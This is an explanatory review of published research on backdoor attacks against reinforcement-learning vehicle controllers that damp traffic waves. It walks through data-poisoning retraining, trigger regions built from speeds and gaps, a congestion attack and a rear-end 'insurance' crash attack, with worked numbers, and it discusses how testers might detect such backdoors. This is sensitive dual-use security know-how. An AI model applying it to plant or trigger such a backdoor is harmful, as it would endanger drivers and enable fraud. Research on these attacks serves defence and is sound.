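# Backdoor attacks on learned traffic controllers for connected and autonomous vehicles

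## Learned vehicle controllers, traffic waves and backdoors

A backdoor attack on a vehicle controller tampers with its training so that it drives well in ordinary traffic but brakes or accelerates wrongly when the vehicles around it are at certain speeds and distances. The targets are learned controllers, which choose acceleration using a rule fitted to data or simulated experience, instead of one written by an engineer as in conventional cruise control. Many learned controllers are designed to improve mixed traffic, in which automated and human-driven vehicles share the road, because a few carefully driven vehicles can smooth the traffic behind them. Some of the automated vehicles are also connected, meaning they exchange data with a server or with each other.

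One car among twenty can clear a traffic jam through its influence on the cars around it. An attacker could presumably use the same influence to recreate the jam.

### Jams without a bottleneck

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan showed that a traffic jam can form without a crash, a merge or a closed lane. In their experiment, 22 cars drove around a single-lane circuit of 230 metres, with the drivers holding a steady 30 km/h (*Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, Plus magazine, 2008). Traffic flowed smoothly at first. Then a shock wave formed and travelled backwards around the ring, so that some cars almost stopped and others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, from the same group, reported in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (2009) that the jam formed roughly ten minutes after the uniform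 start.

According to *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020), stop-and-go waves result from human reaction time combined with short distances between cars. Suppose a car drops its speed by 2 m/s and the driver behind reacts one second later. The gap, measured from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, shrinks by two metres. To restore it, the follower has to drive slower than the leader for a while, so the next driver faces a bigger drop in speed. The drop grows from car to car until one stops. Each driver brakes a little later and further back, so the band of braking and re-accelerating, called a stop-and-go wave, travels backwards while the cars move forwards. In sparse traffic, large gaps absorb the disturbance, so it shrinks from car to car. Engineers call this string stability.

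### One car that removes the wave

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the ring experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre track. The only change was that a computer could take over the speed of one car while a person steered. The other drivers were told to drive as in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened. These instructions make waves more likely, but they also stop the human drivers from smoothing the flow themselves, so any smoothing comes from the computer-controlled car.

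In the best-documented run, a wave appeared after 79 seconds, and the team switched on the controller, FollowerStopper, at 126 seconds. FollowerStopper is a hand-written rule with four cases. At large gaps it commands a chosen speed. As the gap shrinks, it lowers the commanded speed towards the leader's speed and then below it, and at very small gaps it commands zero. The gap thresholds grow with the closing speed (the follower's speed minus the leader's). The controller starts to reduce the commanded speed at a gap of 6 metres if both cars are driving at the same speed, and at 15 metres if the follower is closing at 3 m/s.

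The team then raised the chosen speed in steps. At 7.5 m/s the car matched the average speed of the traffic almost exactly and hardly ever needed to brake, and the wave almost disappeared. At 8.0 m/s the car was slightly faster than the traffic and repeatedly closed in on the car ahead, and a wave returned. The wave shrank again when the speed went back to 7.5 m/s, then reappeared when the human driver took over at 463 seconds. Two further runs used a specially trained human driver and a different hand-written rule, a proportional-integral controller that estimates the average speed of the traffic from the car's own recent speeds. The figures compare the interval with waves against the best interval under control, which somewhat overstates the controllers' benefit.

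| Who set the speed of the one car | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained human driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| Proportional-integral controller | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The 8.0 m/s interval is the part of the experiment most relevant to tampering. Changing one car's target speed by half a metre per second was enough to bring a wave back to a ring of 21 cars, and a passenger would not have recognised the driving as dangerous.

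### Reinforcement learning on this task

FollowerStopper needs somebody to supply the right target speed, and a ring road is about as simple as traffic gets. Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rule with trial and error in a simulator. At each step $t$ the simulator supplies a state $s_t$ (speeds and positions of the vehicles), the controller outputs an action $a_t$ (an acceleration), and the simulator returns the next state together with a number, the reward $r_t$. Training searches for the controller that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

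$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

Training uses two neural networks. The policy network turns a state into an acceleration, and the value network estimates how much reward will follow. This estimate matters because a wave takes a long time to grow, so the reward at the moment of braking carries little information about it. Training adjusts the value network until its estimate at one step agrees with the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times its estimate at the next step. It adjusts the policy network to raise the estimated value. Only the policy network has to be installed in the car after training.

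*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller whose policy network has four hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its main inputs are the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. It also receives target speeds for the road ahead, which a central planner computes from live traffic data. It outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². Training took about six hours on 90 processors. In simulations of recorded drives with many stop-and-go waves, fuel savings exceeded 15% when 4% of vehicles used the controller.

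The reward carries the designers' intentions, and it is where most of the trouble starts. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, settled on

$$r_t = 1 - c_1 a_t^2 - c_2\,(v_t - v_t^{\text{target}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_t^i - c_4 P_t ,$$

where $v_t$ is the car's speed, $a_t$ here is its actual acceleration, $E_t^i$ is the fuel that vehicle $i$ burns at that moment, and $P_t$ equals 1 if the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise. The weights $c_1$ to $c_4$ set the balance. In words: stay near the target speed, change speed gently, save fuel for yourself and the cars behind, and keep a reasonable distance. The team needed several attempts to get there. Under the earliest reward, which counted only the car's own fuel and acceleration, simulated cars crashed, because a crash ended the penalties. The crashes stopped after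 the team counted the fuel of the 24 following cars as well and lengthened the training runs.

Nobody wrote the crashing or the good behaviour into the code, and nobody could have found either by reading it. A reader can check FollowerStopper line by line, but a policy network's rule exists only as thousands of fitted numbers, and people judge it by watching the vehicle drive.

For that reason designers put hand-written limits around the network. Lichtlé and colleagues used an override based on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. As a precaution, they inflated the car's own speed in this calculation. Whenever the result fell to 6 seconds or less, the car braked at its maximum, whatever the network's output. With both cars at 30 m/s, this enforces a gap of at least 30 metres. Tampering with the training data doesn't change an override like this, so the override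 should offer some protection against a backdoor meant to cause a collision. It offers little against one meant to cause traffic waves, since a car can brake and accelerate needlessly while keeping a safe distance.

### Simulated roads and simulated drivers

Most of this research runs on shared tools. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is a traffic simulator that moves every vehicle individually. Flow is a framework built around it that lets researchers train controllers by reinforcement learning on ring roads and larger networks. The human drivers in these simulations are equations, usually the Intelligent Driver Model. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, its gap $s$ and its closing speed $\Delta v$:

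$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + \max\left(0,\; vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right).$$

The first fraction brings the car towards its preferred speed $v_0$. The second compares the actual gap with a desired gap $s^*$, which consists of a minimum distance $s_0$, a margin set by the time gap $T$, and an extra margin when the car is approaching the one ahead. The constants $a$ and $b$ are ordinary acceleration and comfortable braking, and $\delta$ controls how acceleration decreases near the preferred speed.

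Jang and colleagues used $v_0 = 35$ m/s, $T = 1.24$ s, $a = 1.3$ m/s², $b = 2$ m/s², $\delta = 4$ and $s_0 = 2$ m. With these values, a simulated driver following at 10 m/s settles at a gap of about 14.4 metres. If the leader suddenly slows by 2 m/s, the desired gap rises to about 20.6 metres and the driver brakes at roughly 1.35 m/s². Lichtlé and colleagues chose parameters that make the model unstable below 18 m/s, so that waves grow.

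The model simplifies human driving. Its simulated drivers always respond to the car ahead and are never distracted. In the model's pure mathematical form they also never crash, although small time steps and mixed vehicle types can still produce collisions in practice. Results about how far a wave spreads depend on how closely the model matches real drivers.

The usual test case copies Sugiyama's ring. In *Optimal Smoothing Distribution Exploration for Backdoor Neutralization in Deep Learning-based Traffic Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a version with 21 vehicles on a 230-metre ring. One vehicle has a learned controller, which sets its acceleration using only its own state and that of the vehicle ahead. For the first 100 seconds, all the vehicles follow a model of human driving, and their speeds oscillate heavily. Then the controller takes over, and within about 50 seconds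 all the vehicles are moving at around 3.8 m/s with gaps of around 5 metres. The attack experiments measure damage against this behaviour, which is that of a clean (untampered) controller.

### Learned controllers on real roads

Wave-damping controllers have been tested on a public highway. The CIRCLES project, a consortium of universities, first put four cars with learned controllers on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. From 14 to 18 November 2022, it ran a test on the same highway with 100 Nissan Rogues, which Jang and colleagues call the largest deployment of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic as of 2023. On Monday, most of the cars ran their factory cruise control and only five used the learned controller. Bad weather cancelled the main run on Tuesday. More than 80 cars drove with the learned controller on Wednesday and on Thursday, when the server that supplied target speeds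 responded slowly or not at all. All 100 ran on Friday.

The controller in those cars adjusted two settings of the factory cruise control, maximum speed and following distance, and left acceleration to the factory system. The controllers in the backdoor literature command acceleration themselves. To fit as many vehicle types as possible, the team had also removed the distance to the leader from the network's inputs and kept only a flag for whether any vehicle was within about 80 metres. A trigger made of precise gaps and leader speeds therefore could not have reached that network directly. Another limit kept each speed command between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. These choices were made for compatibility and comfort, but they also limit what a tampered network could do.

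It is harder to say whether the cars smoothed the traffic, because there is no record of the same mornings without them and traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison. Jang and colleagues instead used roadside cameras to compare vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back. Speeds varied less and estimated fuel use was lower among the closer vehicles. This is consistent with a smoothing effect, but the team presents the result as preliminary. The headline energy saving of 9% comes from simulation.

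Jang, Lichtle and colleagues published the study as *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening* (2025). *Smoothing Methods*, a publication list from the CSL@Vanderbilt laboratory, also includes a 2025 paper by Amaury Hayat with experimental evidence that a single automated vehicle can dissipate waves in dense traffic, though it uses explicit rules rather than learning. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) includes a simulated task in which a learned controller damps oscillations among modelled human drivers. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) covers learned control of roadside speed limits that change with traffic.

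### What makes a controller backdoored

Wang and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, define a backdoor by two conditions. Write $M$ for the clean controller and $M^{\text{adv}}$ for the tampered one. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of all inputs the controller might receive and $\mathcal{T}$ the small part of it that the attacker has picked as triggers. For each trigger $x$ the attacker has a desired output $y(x)$, here a wrong acceleration. On the triggers, the tampered controller has to do what the attacker wants:

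$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}}\big(\lVert M^{\text{adv}}(x) - y(x)\rVert > \epsilon^{\text{adv}}\big) < \delta^{\text{adv}}.$$

Everywhere else it has to match the clean controller:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{T}}\big(\lVert M^{\text{adv}}(x) - M(x)\rVert > \epsilon^{\text{ben}}\big) < \delta^{\text{ben}}.$$

The $\epsilon$ terms are tolerances for how far an output may stray, and the $\delta$ terms are small probabilities of straying further. Attackers usually produce such a controller by adding or altering examples in its training data, which is called data poisoning. Wang and colleagues used this method for two attacks. The congestion attack makes the car brake and accelerate so that a traffic wave forms, and the crash attack, which they call an insurance attack, makes the car run into the one ahead.

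Backdoors are hard for testers to detect because a backdoored controller must match the clean one outside $\mathcal{T}$, and a test drive through ordinary traffic samples almost entirely from there. This requirement applies to single outputs, but each second's acceleration changes the next second's gap. Small differences could in principle add up over a long drive, so researchers also have to run whole simulations and compare the resulting traffic.

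Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, though people often confuse the two. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that an untampered model gets it wrong. To use one against a car, the attacker has to falsify the sensor data while the car is driving. A backdoor is in the model itself, and its trigger can be a real traffic situation, such as the car ahead being at a certain distance and speed. In that case the radar measures the distance and speed correctly but the model responds wrongly, so checking the sensors for spoofing would find nothing.

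In image recognition, where most backdoor research began, a trigger might be a visible object, such as a sticky note on a traffic sign or a pair of sunglasses on a face. A trigger built from vehicle speeds and the gaps between vehicles can look like ordinary traffic, where both fluctuate anyway.

### Who could plant one, and who could set it off

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has access to the genuine training data, manipulates the controller and gives the result to the user. This could be an outside firm that trains controllers for a vehicle maker, or someone who publishes a trained controller for others to reuse. Researchers on image models have shown that a backdoor can survive when a developer builds a new model on top of a tampered one. A data supplier would be a weaker attacker because it can influence the examples but not the training itself.

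In the 2022 highway test, the team trained the network in simulation, exported it to a standard file format, loaded it onto a small computer in each car, and checked that the copy gave the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. This check is useful for catching conversion errors, but a backdoored network would pass it because a faithful copy includes the backdoor.

Activating the backdoor requires no access to the car. In the scenario Wang and colleagues describe, a nearby human driver, typically in the car directly ahead, adjusts speed and distance until the trigger combination occurs. The driver has only partial control, because the gap also depends on the automated car and the rest of the traffic. The person who activates the backdoor need not be the one who planted it, and a driver could activate it by accident, since real traffic can produce the trigger states. How often that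 would happen depends on how rare the chosen states are, which a simulation can measure. Wang and colleagues planted and activated their backdoors in the SUMO simulator, without a physical vehicle.

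## The congestion attack: a controller that brings the jam back

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Watch your back*, took a controller that clears traffic jams and retrained it so that a nearby driver could make it cause one. They later reworked the study as *Stop-and-Go*, which IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security published in 2021. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, had already trained a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign carried a particular sticker. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, had planted backdoors in programs that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning. In both cases the trigger was a mark on an image. A traffic-smoothing controller receives a few speeds and distances, not an image, so Wang and colleagues had to make their trigger from those speeds and distances.

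### The ring and the clean controller

*Stop-and-Go* uses the usual simulated ring of 21 vehicles. The clean controller takes over one car at 100 seconds and, within about 50 seconds, gets the traffic moving steadily at 3.8 m/s with 5-metre gaps.

The controller's inputs are its own speed, the leader's speed and the distance between the two cars. One part of its training reward grows as the speeds of all the vehicles approach a desired speed, and the other grows as those speeds change less from one time step to the next. The reward covers the whole ring, but the controller has no data on 19 of the 21 cars. It has to learn to follow the car ahead in a way that also calms the traffic behind. The policy network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 67,000 parameters.

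### Retraining on poisoned examples

Wang and colleagues started from the finished clean controller. They gave it 80,000 traffic states and recorded the acceleration it output for each. They then added 800 pairs, about 1% of the total, that combined trigger states with harmful accelerations, and retrained the network to reproduce the whole set.

The clean pairs matter as much as the harmful ones because they preserve the network's earlier behaviour in ordinary traffic. The retrained controller therefore still removes the waves and earns nearly the same total reward. The harmful pairs change its output in only a small part of its input range. With three inputs and 67,000 adjustable parameters, the network can easily learn both behaviours.

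Kiourti and colleagues interfered with reinforcement learning by marking some of the game images and changing the rewards that went with them. Marking 20,000 of 80 million states (0.025%) was enough. Wang and colleagues did not change the reward. An auditor who read their reward function and simulator settings would find nothing wrong, because the tampering is in the 800 added pairs and, after retraining, in the network's weights. A customer who receives only the finished network cannot inspect the pairs. Gu and colleagues described such a customer, who outsources the training, tests the network on held-out examples, and accepts it if it scores high enough.

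A data check can't rely on the 1% figure either. Wang and colleagues derived a formula for how many examples would suffice to describe the trigger region to a given accuracy. The number doesn't depend on the size of the clean dataset, so the poisoned share would shrink as the clean dataset grew. The formula is extremely conservative, though. For an error equal to a tenth of a quantity's range, it gives about 1.8 billion examples. The experiments showed that 800 were enough, which the theory doesn't explain.

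### A trigger made of traffic

An attacker can only create traffic states that are physically possible, whereas a sticker can go on any sign. Cars can't overlap, and on a closed ring a gap can't exceed the space that the other cars leave free. *Watch your back*, which used 22 vehicles, set fixed limits. It kept speeds between 0 and 10 m/s, and it kept gaps below 120 metres because 22 cars of 5 metres each take up the other 110 metres of the ring.

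*Stop-and-Go* replaced the fixed limits with probabilities estimated from the simulated traffic. For a speed $v$ in the trigger, the condition has the form

$$\mathbb{P}\big(v \le v^{\max}\big) \ge 1-\delta^{v}, \qquad \delta^{v}=0.05,$$

where $v^{\max}$ is the maximum speed, which varies at random. In words, the speed has to be one that vehicles in this traffic could reach, with a probability of at least 95%. A matching condition says that the distance between two vehicles must be no smaller than the minimum spacing, again with a probability of at least 95%.

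Two further conditions make the state suitable for starting a wave. The automated car has to be driving at about 4 m/s, fast for this ring, so that hard braking produces a large drop in speed. The trigger distances also have to account for the critical distance, the spacing at which a human follower has to brake hard. Wang and colleagues chose them based on their estimate of how the critical distance varies in the simulated traffic.

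The triggers form a region of traffic states centred on 3.94 m/s for the automated car, 3.35 m/s for its leader and 12.31 metres between them. A single exact state would be almost useless to an attacker, because the driver in front can't hit precise values. The backdoor still worked in the published run, where the leader's speed and the distance between the cars differed from these central values by 0.29 m/s and 1.14 metres.

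The trigger region also lies among ordinary traffic states. Wang and colleagues measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a state is from the average, adjusted for how speeds and spacings normally vary together. The centre of the region scored 15.48, below the threshold of 26.98 that enclosed about 99% of the genuine data, so an alarm for unusual traffic set at that threshold would not have gone off.

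*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) explains how this differs from the Atari attack. In the Atari attack, a third party alters the observation after the environment has produced it. The environment can also produce the trigger itself, for instance when several agents interact, and the congestion trigger arises this way, from one car following another. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) later applied the idea to learned traffic lights, with a special way of driving as the trigger.

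### From 155 to 180 seconds

At 155 seconds, the attacker slows the leader to 3.64 m/s. The automated car, travelling 13.45 metres behind at 3.99 m/s, brakes at 2.1 m/s². At 160 seconds it accelerates at 0.59 m/s², even though the leader has slowed further to 2.19 m/s. Stop-and-go waves appear around 180 seconds, and some vehicles stop completely. In the same trigger state, the clean controller accelerates gently at 0.18 m/s² and no congestion forms.

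The braking at 155 seconds had no basis in the traffic. The car was closing on its leader at 0.35 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 38 seconds. If the leader had kept its speed, a deceleration of 0.005 m/s² would have been enough to match it before the two cars met. The gap was also more than twice the usual 5 metres, which is presumably why the clean controller speeds up a little. (Wang and colleagues define the distance as bumper to bumper for their crash attack and presumably mean the same here. If they measured it from front to front, the gap would be about 8.5 metres and the braking would still be needless.)

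The comparison with the clean controller matters a lot because the leader slowed by almost 1.5 m/s between 155 and 160 seconds, which could disturb the traffic even with a harmless car behind it. Wang and colleagues describe the clean run only as one in which the controller encounters the trigger state. If the leader slowed just as much after the trigger in that run, the backdoor explains the jam. Otherwise, the leader's slowdown could have caused part of it.

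In *Watch your back*, the team had used a different trigger, in which the leader was much slower than the automated car and only about 5 metres ahead.

| Moment | Automated car (m/s) | Leader (m/s) | Distance (m) | Backdoored command (m/s²) | Clean command (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Watch your back*, 164 s | 5.17 | 2.20 | 4.90 | −2.90 | −0.84 |
| *Stop-and-Go*, 155 s | 3.99 | 3.64 | 13.45 | −2.1 | +0.18 |
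| *Stop-and-Go*, 160 s | 3.16 | 2.19 | 12.99 | +0.59 | not given |

In the earlier run, the car had to brake. It was closing at almost 3 m/s and would have reached its leader in under two seconds, and avoiding this required a steady deceleration of about 0.9 m/s². The clean controller braked at about that rate, and the backdoored one braked more than three times as hard. A passenger would have noticed firm braking behind a slow car, as a nervous but competent driver might do. The later trigger produces a clearer error, since no driver needs to brake hard with 13 metres free and the leader at nearly the same speed. But testers have less reason to check this calmer traffic situation.

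### Why two ordinary commands are enough

Neither command in the later run is extreme, since both fall within the range of −3 to 1.5 m/s² that Lichtlé and colleagues allowed their highway controller. The braking was also short. Sustained braking at 2.1 m/s² would have stopped the car in just under two seconds, but five seconds later it was still moving at 3.16 m/s.

The commands can be this mild because traffic on the ring is unstable. In the first 100 seconds, the simulated drivers turn small fluctuations into full stop-and-go waves without an attack. Afterwards, the ring stays calm only because one car keeps absorbing the fluctuations. An attacker therefore only has to make that car create a disturbance, which the drivers behind it will amplify into a jam.

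Between 155 and 160 seconds, the automated car's speed fell by 0.83 m/s. If each of the 20 other drivers on the ring slowed by 8% more than the car ahead, the drop would reach about 3.9 m/s by the last driver, enough to stop a car travelling at 3.8 m/s. If the disturbance took 1.25 seconds to pass from one car to the next, it would get around the ring in 25 seconds, which is the time between the braking and the new waves. The 8% is an assumption chosen for illustration, and real amplification depends on speed and spacing.

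At 160 seconds the car makes things worse by accelerating when it is already almost 1 m/s faster than its leader. It closes the gap and will soon have to brake again, which will make the cars behind it slow down again too. Stern and colleagues observed something similar with real cars. When a controlled car was set slightly too fast, it repeatedly closed in on the car ahead, and a wave returned.

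It isn't clear that the retraining planted this second command. Wang and colleagues report what the clean controller would have done at 155 seconds but not at 160, and a clean controller might also accelerate to close a gap of 13 metres. If so, the attack needs only one wrong command, the braking, and the car's normal tendency to close a wide gap produces the acceleration. That would make the attack harder to stop, because a defender who removed every harmful acceleration would still have to deal with the braking.

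Outside the trigger region, the backdoored controller should behave like the clean one and start clearing the wave it caused, which takes the clean controller about 50 seconds. Wang and colleagues do not report how long their jam lasted. It might last longer than 50 seconds if the attacker's car repeats the manoeuvre, or if the wave itself brings the two cars' speeds and gap back into the trigger region. The second possibility seems realistic because stop-and-go traffic passes through many combinations of speed and gap, but checking it would take a longer simulation.

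### Finding the source of the wave

Wang and colleagues point out that the source of such a wave is hard to pinpoint. The first cars stop some 25 seconds after the cause, and they can be far behind the car that braked because the wave moves backwards through the traffic. An investigator who traces the wave to the automated car finds that the car ahead of it slowed first, so its braking looks like an ordinary reaction to an ordinary driver. Sugiyama's experiment also showed that drivers in dense traffic cause waves on their own.

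The car's own records would be more useful. If the car logs the controller's inputs and commands, an investigator can feed the same inputs to a clean controller and compare the outputs. For the state at 155 seconds, the two outputs are −2.1 and +0.18 m/s², a difference that is hard to attribute to rounding or sensor noise. However, a customer who outsourced the training may not have a clean controller to compare with.

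A tester could also search for the trigger region before the car drives, because the controller has only three inputs and almost all their combinations can be checked. With the limits from *Watch your back* and steps of 0.1, two speeds and a distance give about 12 million combinations, which a network this small can process quickly on an ordinary computer. The tester would then look for hard braking where the gap is wide and the closing speed low. This scan should find the trigger from *Stop-and-Go*, because braking at 2.1 m/s² is plainly wrong there. It would do worse with the earlier trigger, where some braking is correct and the tester has to decide how much is too much. The number of combinations multiplies with every added input, so the method soon becomes impractical for controllers that take in several surrounding vehicles.

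### One published run per trigger

*Stop-and-Go* and *Watch your back* each report a single run of the congestion attack. Wang and colleagues repeated their crash attack from 20 random starting conditions and also simulated it on a two-lane ring, but they did neither for the congestion attack. Their 2023 test of a defence also used only the crash attack. The congestion attack therefore has no measured success rate, and we can't tell from these results whether the jam forms nearly every time or only when the traffic happens to be sensitive. Waves formed in both published runs despite different triggers, speeds and numbers of vehicles, which gives some reassurance that the effect isn't limited to one setup.

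The road layout makes the attack easier. It is a single-lane ring, so nobody can overtake, and a wave that travels backwards eventually reaches the automated car again. On an open road, the wave would move away from the car that caused it, and whether it grew or faded would depend on the density of the traffic further back. The simulated human drivers all follow the same car-following model, and the vehicles are all of one type. Real drivers on a ring also produce waves, so the basic mechanism isn't an artefact of the simulator, but how hard a car has to brake to start a wave depends on the model's settings.

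The experiments also assume that the attacker controls the retraining. Kiourti and colleagues had also considered a weaker attacker, who could tamper with the training environment but not with the actions the program chose. Wang and colleagues did not test a comparable attacker. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, criticise research on backdoors in reinforcement learning generally for assuming full access to the training process. An attacker would need an insider or a break-in to use the congestion attack as published against a vehicle maker that trains its controllers on its own machines.

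## The crash attack: accelerating when the car should brake

Wang and colleagues planted the crash attack with the same kind of retraining as the congestion attack, but with different trigger states and a different wrong command. When the car ahead slows down at close range, the automated car accelerates into it. The congestion attack's outcome is hard to predict without a simulator because it depends on 20 simulated drivers amplifying a small disturbance. The crash involves only two cars and takes about a second, so a reader can check most of it by hand.

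### A reason to be hit from behind

The attacker drives the car in front and wants it to be hit to make an insurance claim. Wang and colleagues write that in many countries the rear car is always at fault in such a collision, because it is assumed not to have kept a safe distance. "Always" is probably too strong, since evidence can often overturn that assumption, but the attacker starts with the advantage. The Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a reinsurance company, helped fund the study.

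The published crashes are also mild enough to make the motive believable. In the main run the cars collide with a speed difference of about 9 km/h, which would damage a bumper but probably wouldn't injure the attacker badly. The automated car's log would support the attacker's claim, because it would show the car speeding up towards a slower one. Repeated claims against one model of car would be riskier, since the manufacturer would have good reason to examine the controller.

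### A leader with a good reason to slow down

The congestion trigger exploited the delayed reactions of human drivers in the traffic behind. An automated car has almost no reaction time, so a sudden slowdown ahead isn't enough to cause a crash. The attack has to make the controller give the wrong command when it would normally brake.

To find suitable situations, Wang and colleagues used the equilibrium speed-spacing relation, which gives the speed a driver settles at for a given distance from the car ahead. For their simulated drivers they write it as

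$$\phi(d) = \frac{d - \Delta d^{\min}}{T},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two front bumpers, $\Delta d^{\min}$ is the smallest possible distance and $T$ is the time the driver needs to adapt to a new speed. Suppose $\Delta d^{\min}$ is 6 metres and $T$ is one second. A driver 10 metres behind the next car then settles at 4 m/s, and a driver 8 metres behind settles at 2 m/s. Anyone driving faster than $\phi(d)$ slows down, and anyone driving slower speeds up. Drivers differ in $T$ and $\Delta d^{\min}$, so the relation gives a spread of speeds, and Wang and colleagues apply the same 95% requirement as in the congestion attack.

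In the trigger states, the attacker's car is going faster than this relation allows for its distance from the car in front, and the automated car is close behind. Any driver in the attacker's place would slow down, so the attacker's slowing down would look normal to a witness, and only the automated car behaves abnormally.

The trigger region is centred on 4.02 m/s for the automated car, 1.99 m/s for the leader and a gap of 2.36 metres, with a planted command to accelerate at 0.66 m/s². Those numbers fit together. In one second the automated car would cover 4.35 metres, which is exactly the gap plus the distance the leader travels in that time. (The published formula leaves out the factor of one half in the distance covered while accelerating, but the chosen value agrees with the standard formula.)

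A car closing at 2 m/s with little more than 2 metres left was less unusual than the congestion trigger. Its Mahalanobis distance from the average of the genuine data was 8.8, compared with 15.48 for the congestion trigger. The genuine data presumably include stop-and-go traffic, in which cars regularly close up on each other.

### The second before the crash

In the main single-lane run, the attacker holds the leader at about 2.2 m/s from 308 to 309 seconds. At 308 seconds, the automated car is driving at 3.99 m/s, the leader is at 2.23 m/s and the gap is 2.17 metres. The backdoored controller accelerates at 0.78 m/s², and the cars collide at 309 seconds. Both stop, and the whole ring halts because no car can pass them. When the leader behaves the same way, the clean controller brakes at 2.98 m/s² and avoids the collision.

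If the leader keeps its speed and the command stays the same, the time $t$ until impact follows from

$$\Delta v\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}a t^2 = s,$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $a$ is the automated car's acceleration and $s$ is the gap. The closing speed is 1.76 m/s. With the malicious acceleration, the impact comes after 1.01 seconds, which matches the reported time. With no acceleration at all, it comes after 1.23 seconds.

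So the acceleration brings the crash forward by only 0.22 seconds. It also raises the speed difference at impact from 1.76 to about 2.55 m/s, which makes the collision worse but doesn't cause it. The crash happens because the controller doesn't brake. To avoid the collision, the car has to remove the whole closing speed within the gap, which takes a steady deceleration of at least

$$a_{\min} = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2s} \approx 0.71\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

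That is mild braking. The clean controller brakes about four times as hard, and at that rate it matches the leader's speed after 0.59 seconds and 0.52 metres, with 1.65 metres to spare.

The same arithmetic gives the minimum time the fault must last. If the backdoored controller accelerated for half a second and then returned to normal, the gap would be down to 1.19 metres, but braking at 1.94 m/s² would still prevent the crash. Braking at the clean car's 2.98 m/s² could begin as late as 0.65 seconds after the start and still prevent it. The wrong command must therefore last about two thirds of a second, while the gap shrinks and the state moves away from the centre of the trigger region.

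Wang and colleagues argue that the acceleration will persist because the condition for a crash, once true, stays true as the gap shrinks. This shows that the situation keeps meeting the attacker's definition of a trigger, but it doesn't prove that a trained network will keep giving the wrong output as its inputs change. The evidence that the network does so is that the car crashes.

### Twenty crashes in twenty attempts

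Wang and colleagues repeated the single-lane crash attack from 20 random starting conditions, and it succeeded every time. This is good evidence that the attack works reliably on this ring, because 20 successes in 20 independent attempts make a true success rate below about 86% unlikely by the usual statistical standard.

The figure from the 20 runs is weaker evidence about crash backdoors in general. The runs started from different traffic, but Wang and colleagues don't describe training a separate backdoored controller for each, so we can't infer from the figure how often the retraining works. The simulator also gave the attacker exact control over the leader's speed, which a driver on a real road wouldn't have.

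### Two lanes, and almost no acceleration

Wang and colleagues also built a two-lane ring with 21 vehicles in each lane. The controller for this ring receives the states of the vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes, and it has learned to smooth traffic in both lanes by changing rapidly between them. Hand-written rules like those Stern and colleagues tested can't do this because they only set the car's speed.

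The two-lane trigger still uses only the states of cars in one lane. It is centred on speeds of 4.49 m/s for the automated car and 2.37 m/s for the leader, with a gap of 2.56 metres between them, and the planted acceleration is 0.69 m/s². The poisoned examples keep the lane-change actions from the genuine data, so the attacker changed only the acceleration.

In the published run, the automated car is travelling at 3.80 m/s and the leader at 1.81 m/s, with a gap of 2.08 metres between them. The automated car accelerates at 0.09 m/s², too little for a passenger to feel, and crashes 1.02 seconds later. Without that acceleration, it would have crashed after 1.05 seconds.

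| Run | Automated car (m/s) | Leader (m/s) | Gap (m) | Backdoored command (m/s²) | Clean command (m/s²) | Time to collision at constant speeds (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane | 3.99 | 2.23 | 2.17 | +0.78 | −2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two lanes | 3.80 | 1.81 | 2.08 | +0.09 | −0.98 | 1.05 |
| Single lane, regularised | 3.38 | 2.20 | 2.78 | not given | brakes, rate not given | 2.35 |

The commanded acceleration of 0.09 m/s² is far below the 0.69 m/s² that the retraining aimed for. The speeds in this run were more than half a metre per second below the centre of the trigger region, and the network's output seems to have landed between the planted command and the clean one. The car still crashed, because avoiding the collision required a deceleration of at least 0.95 m/s². It is therefore less important for an attacker that the network reproduce the planted command precisely.

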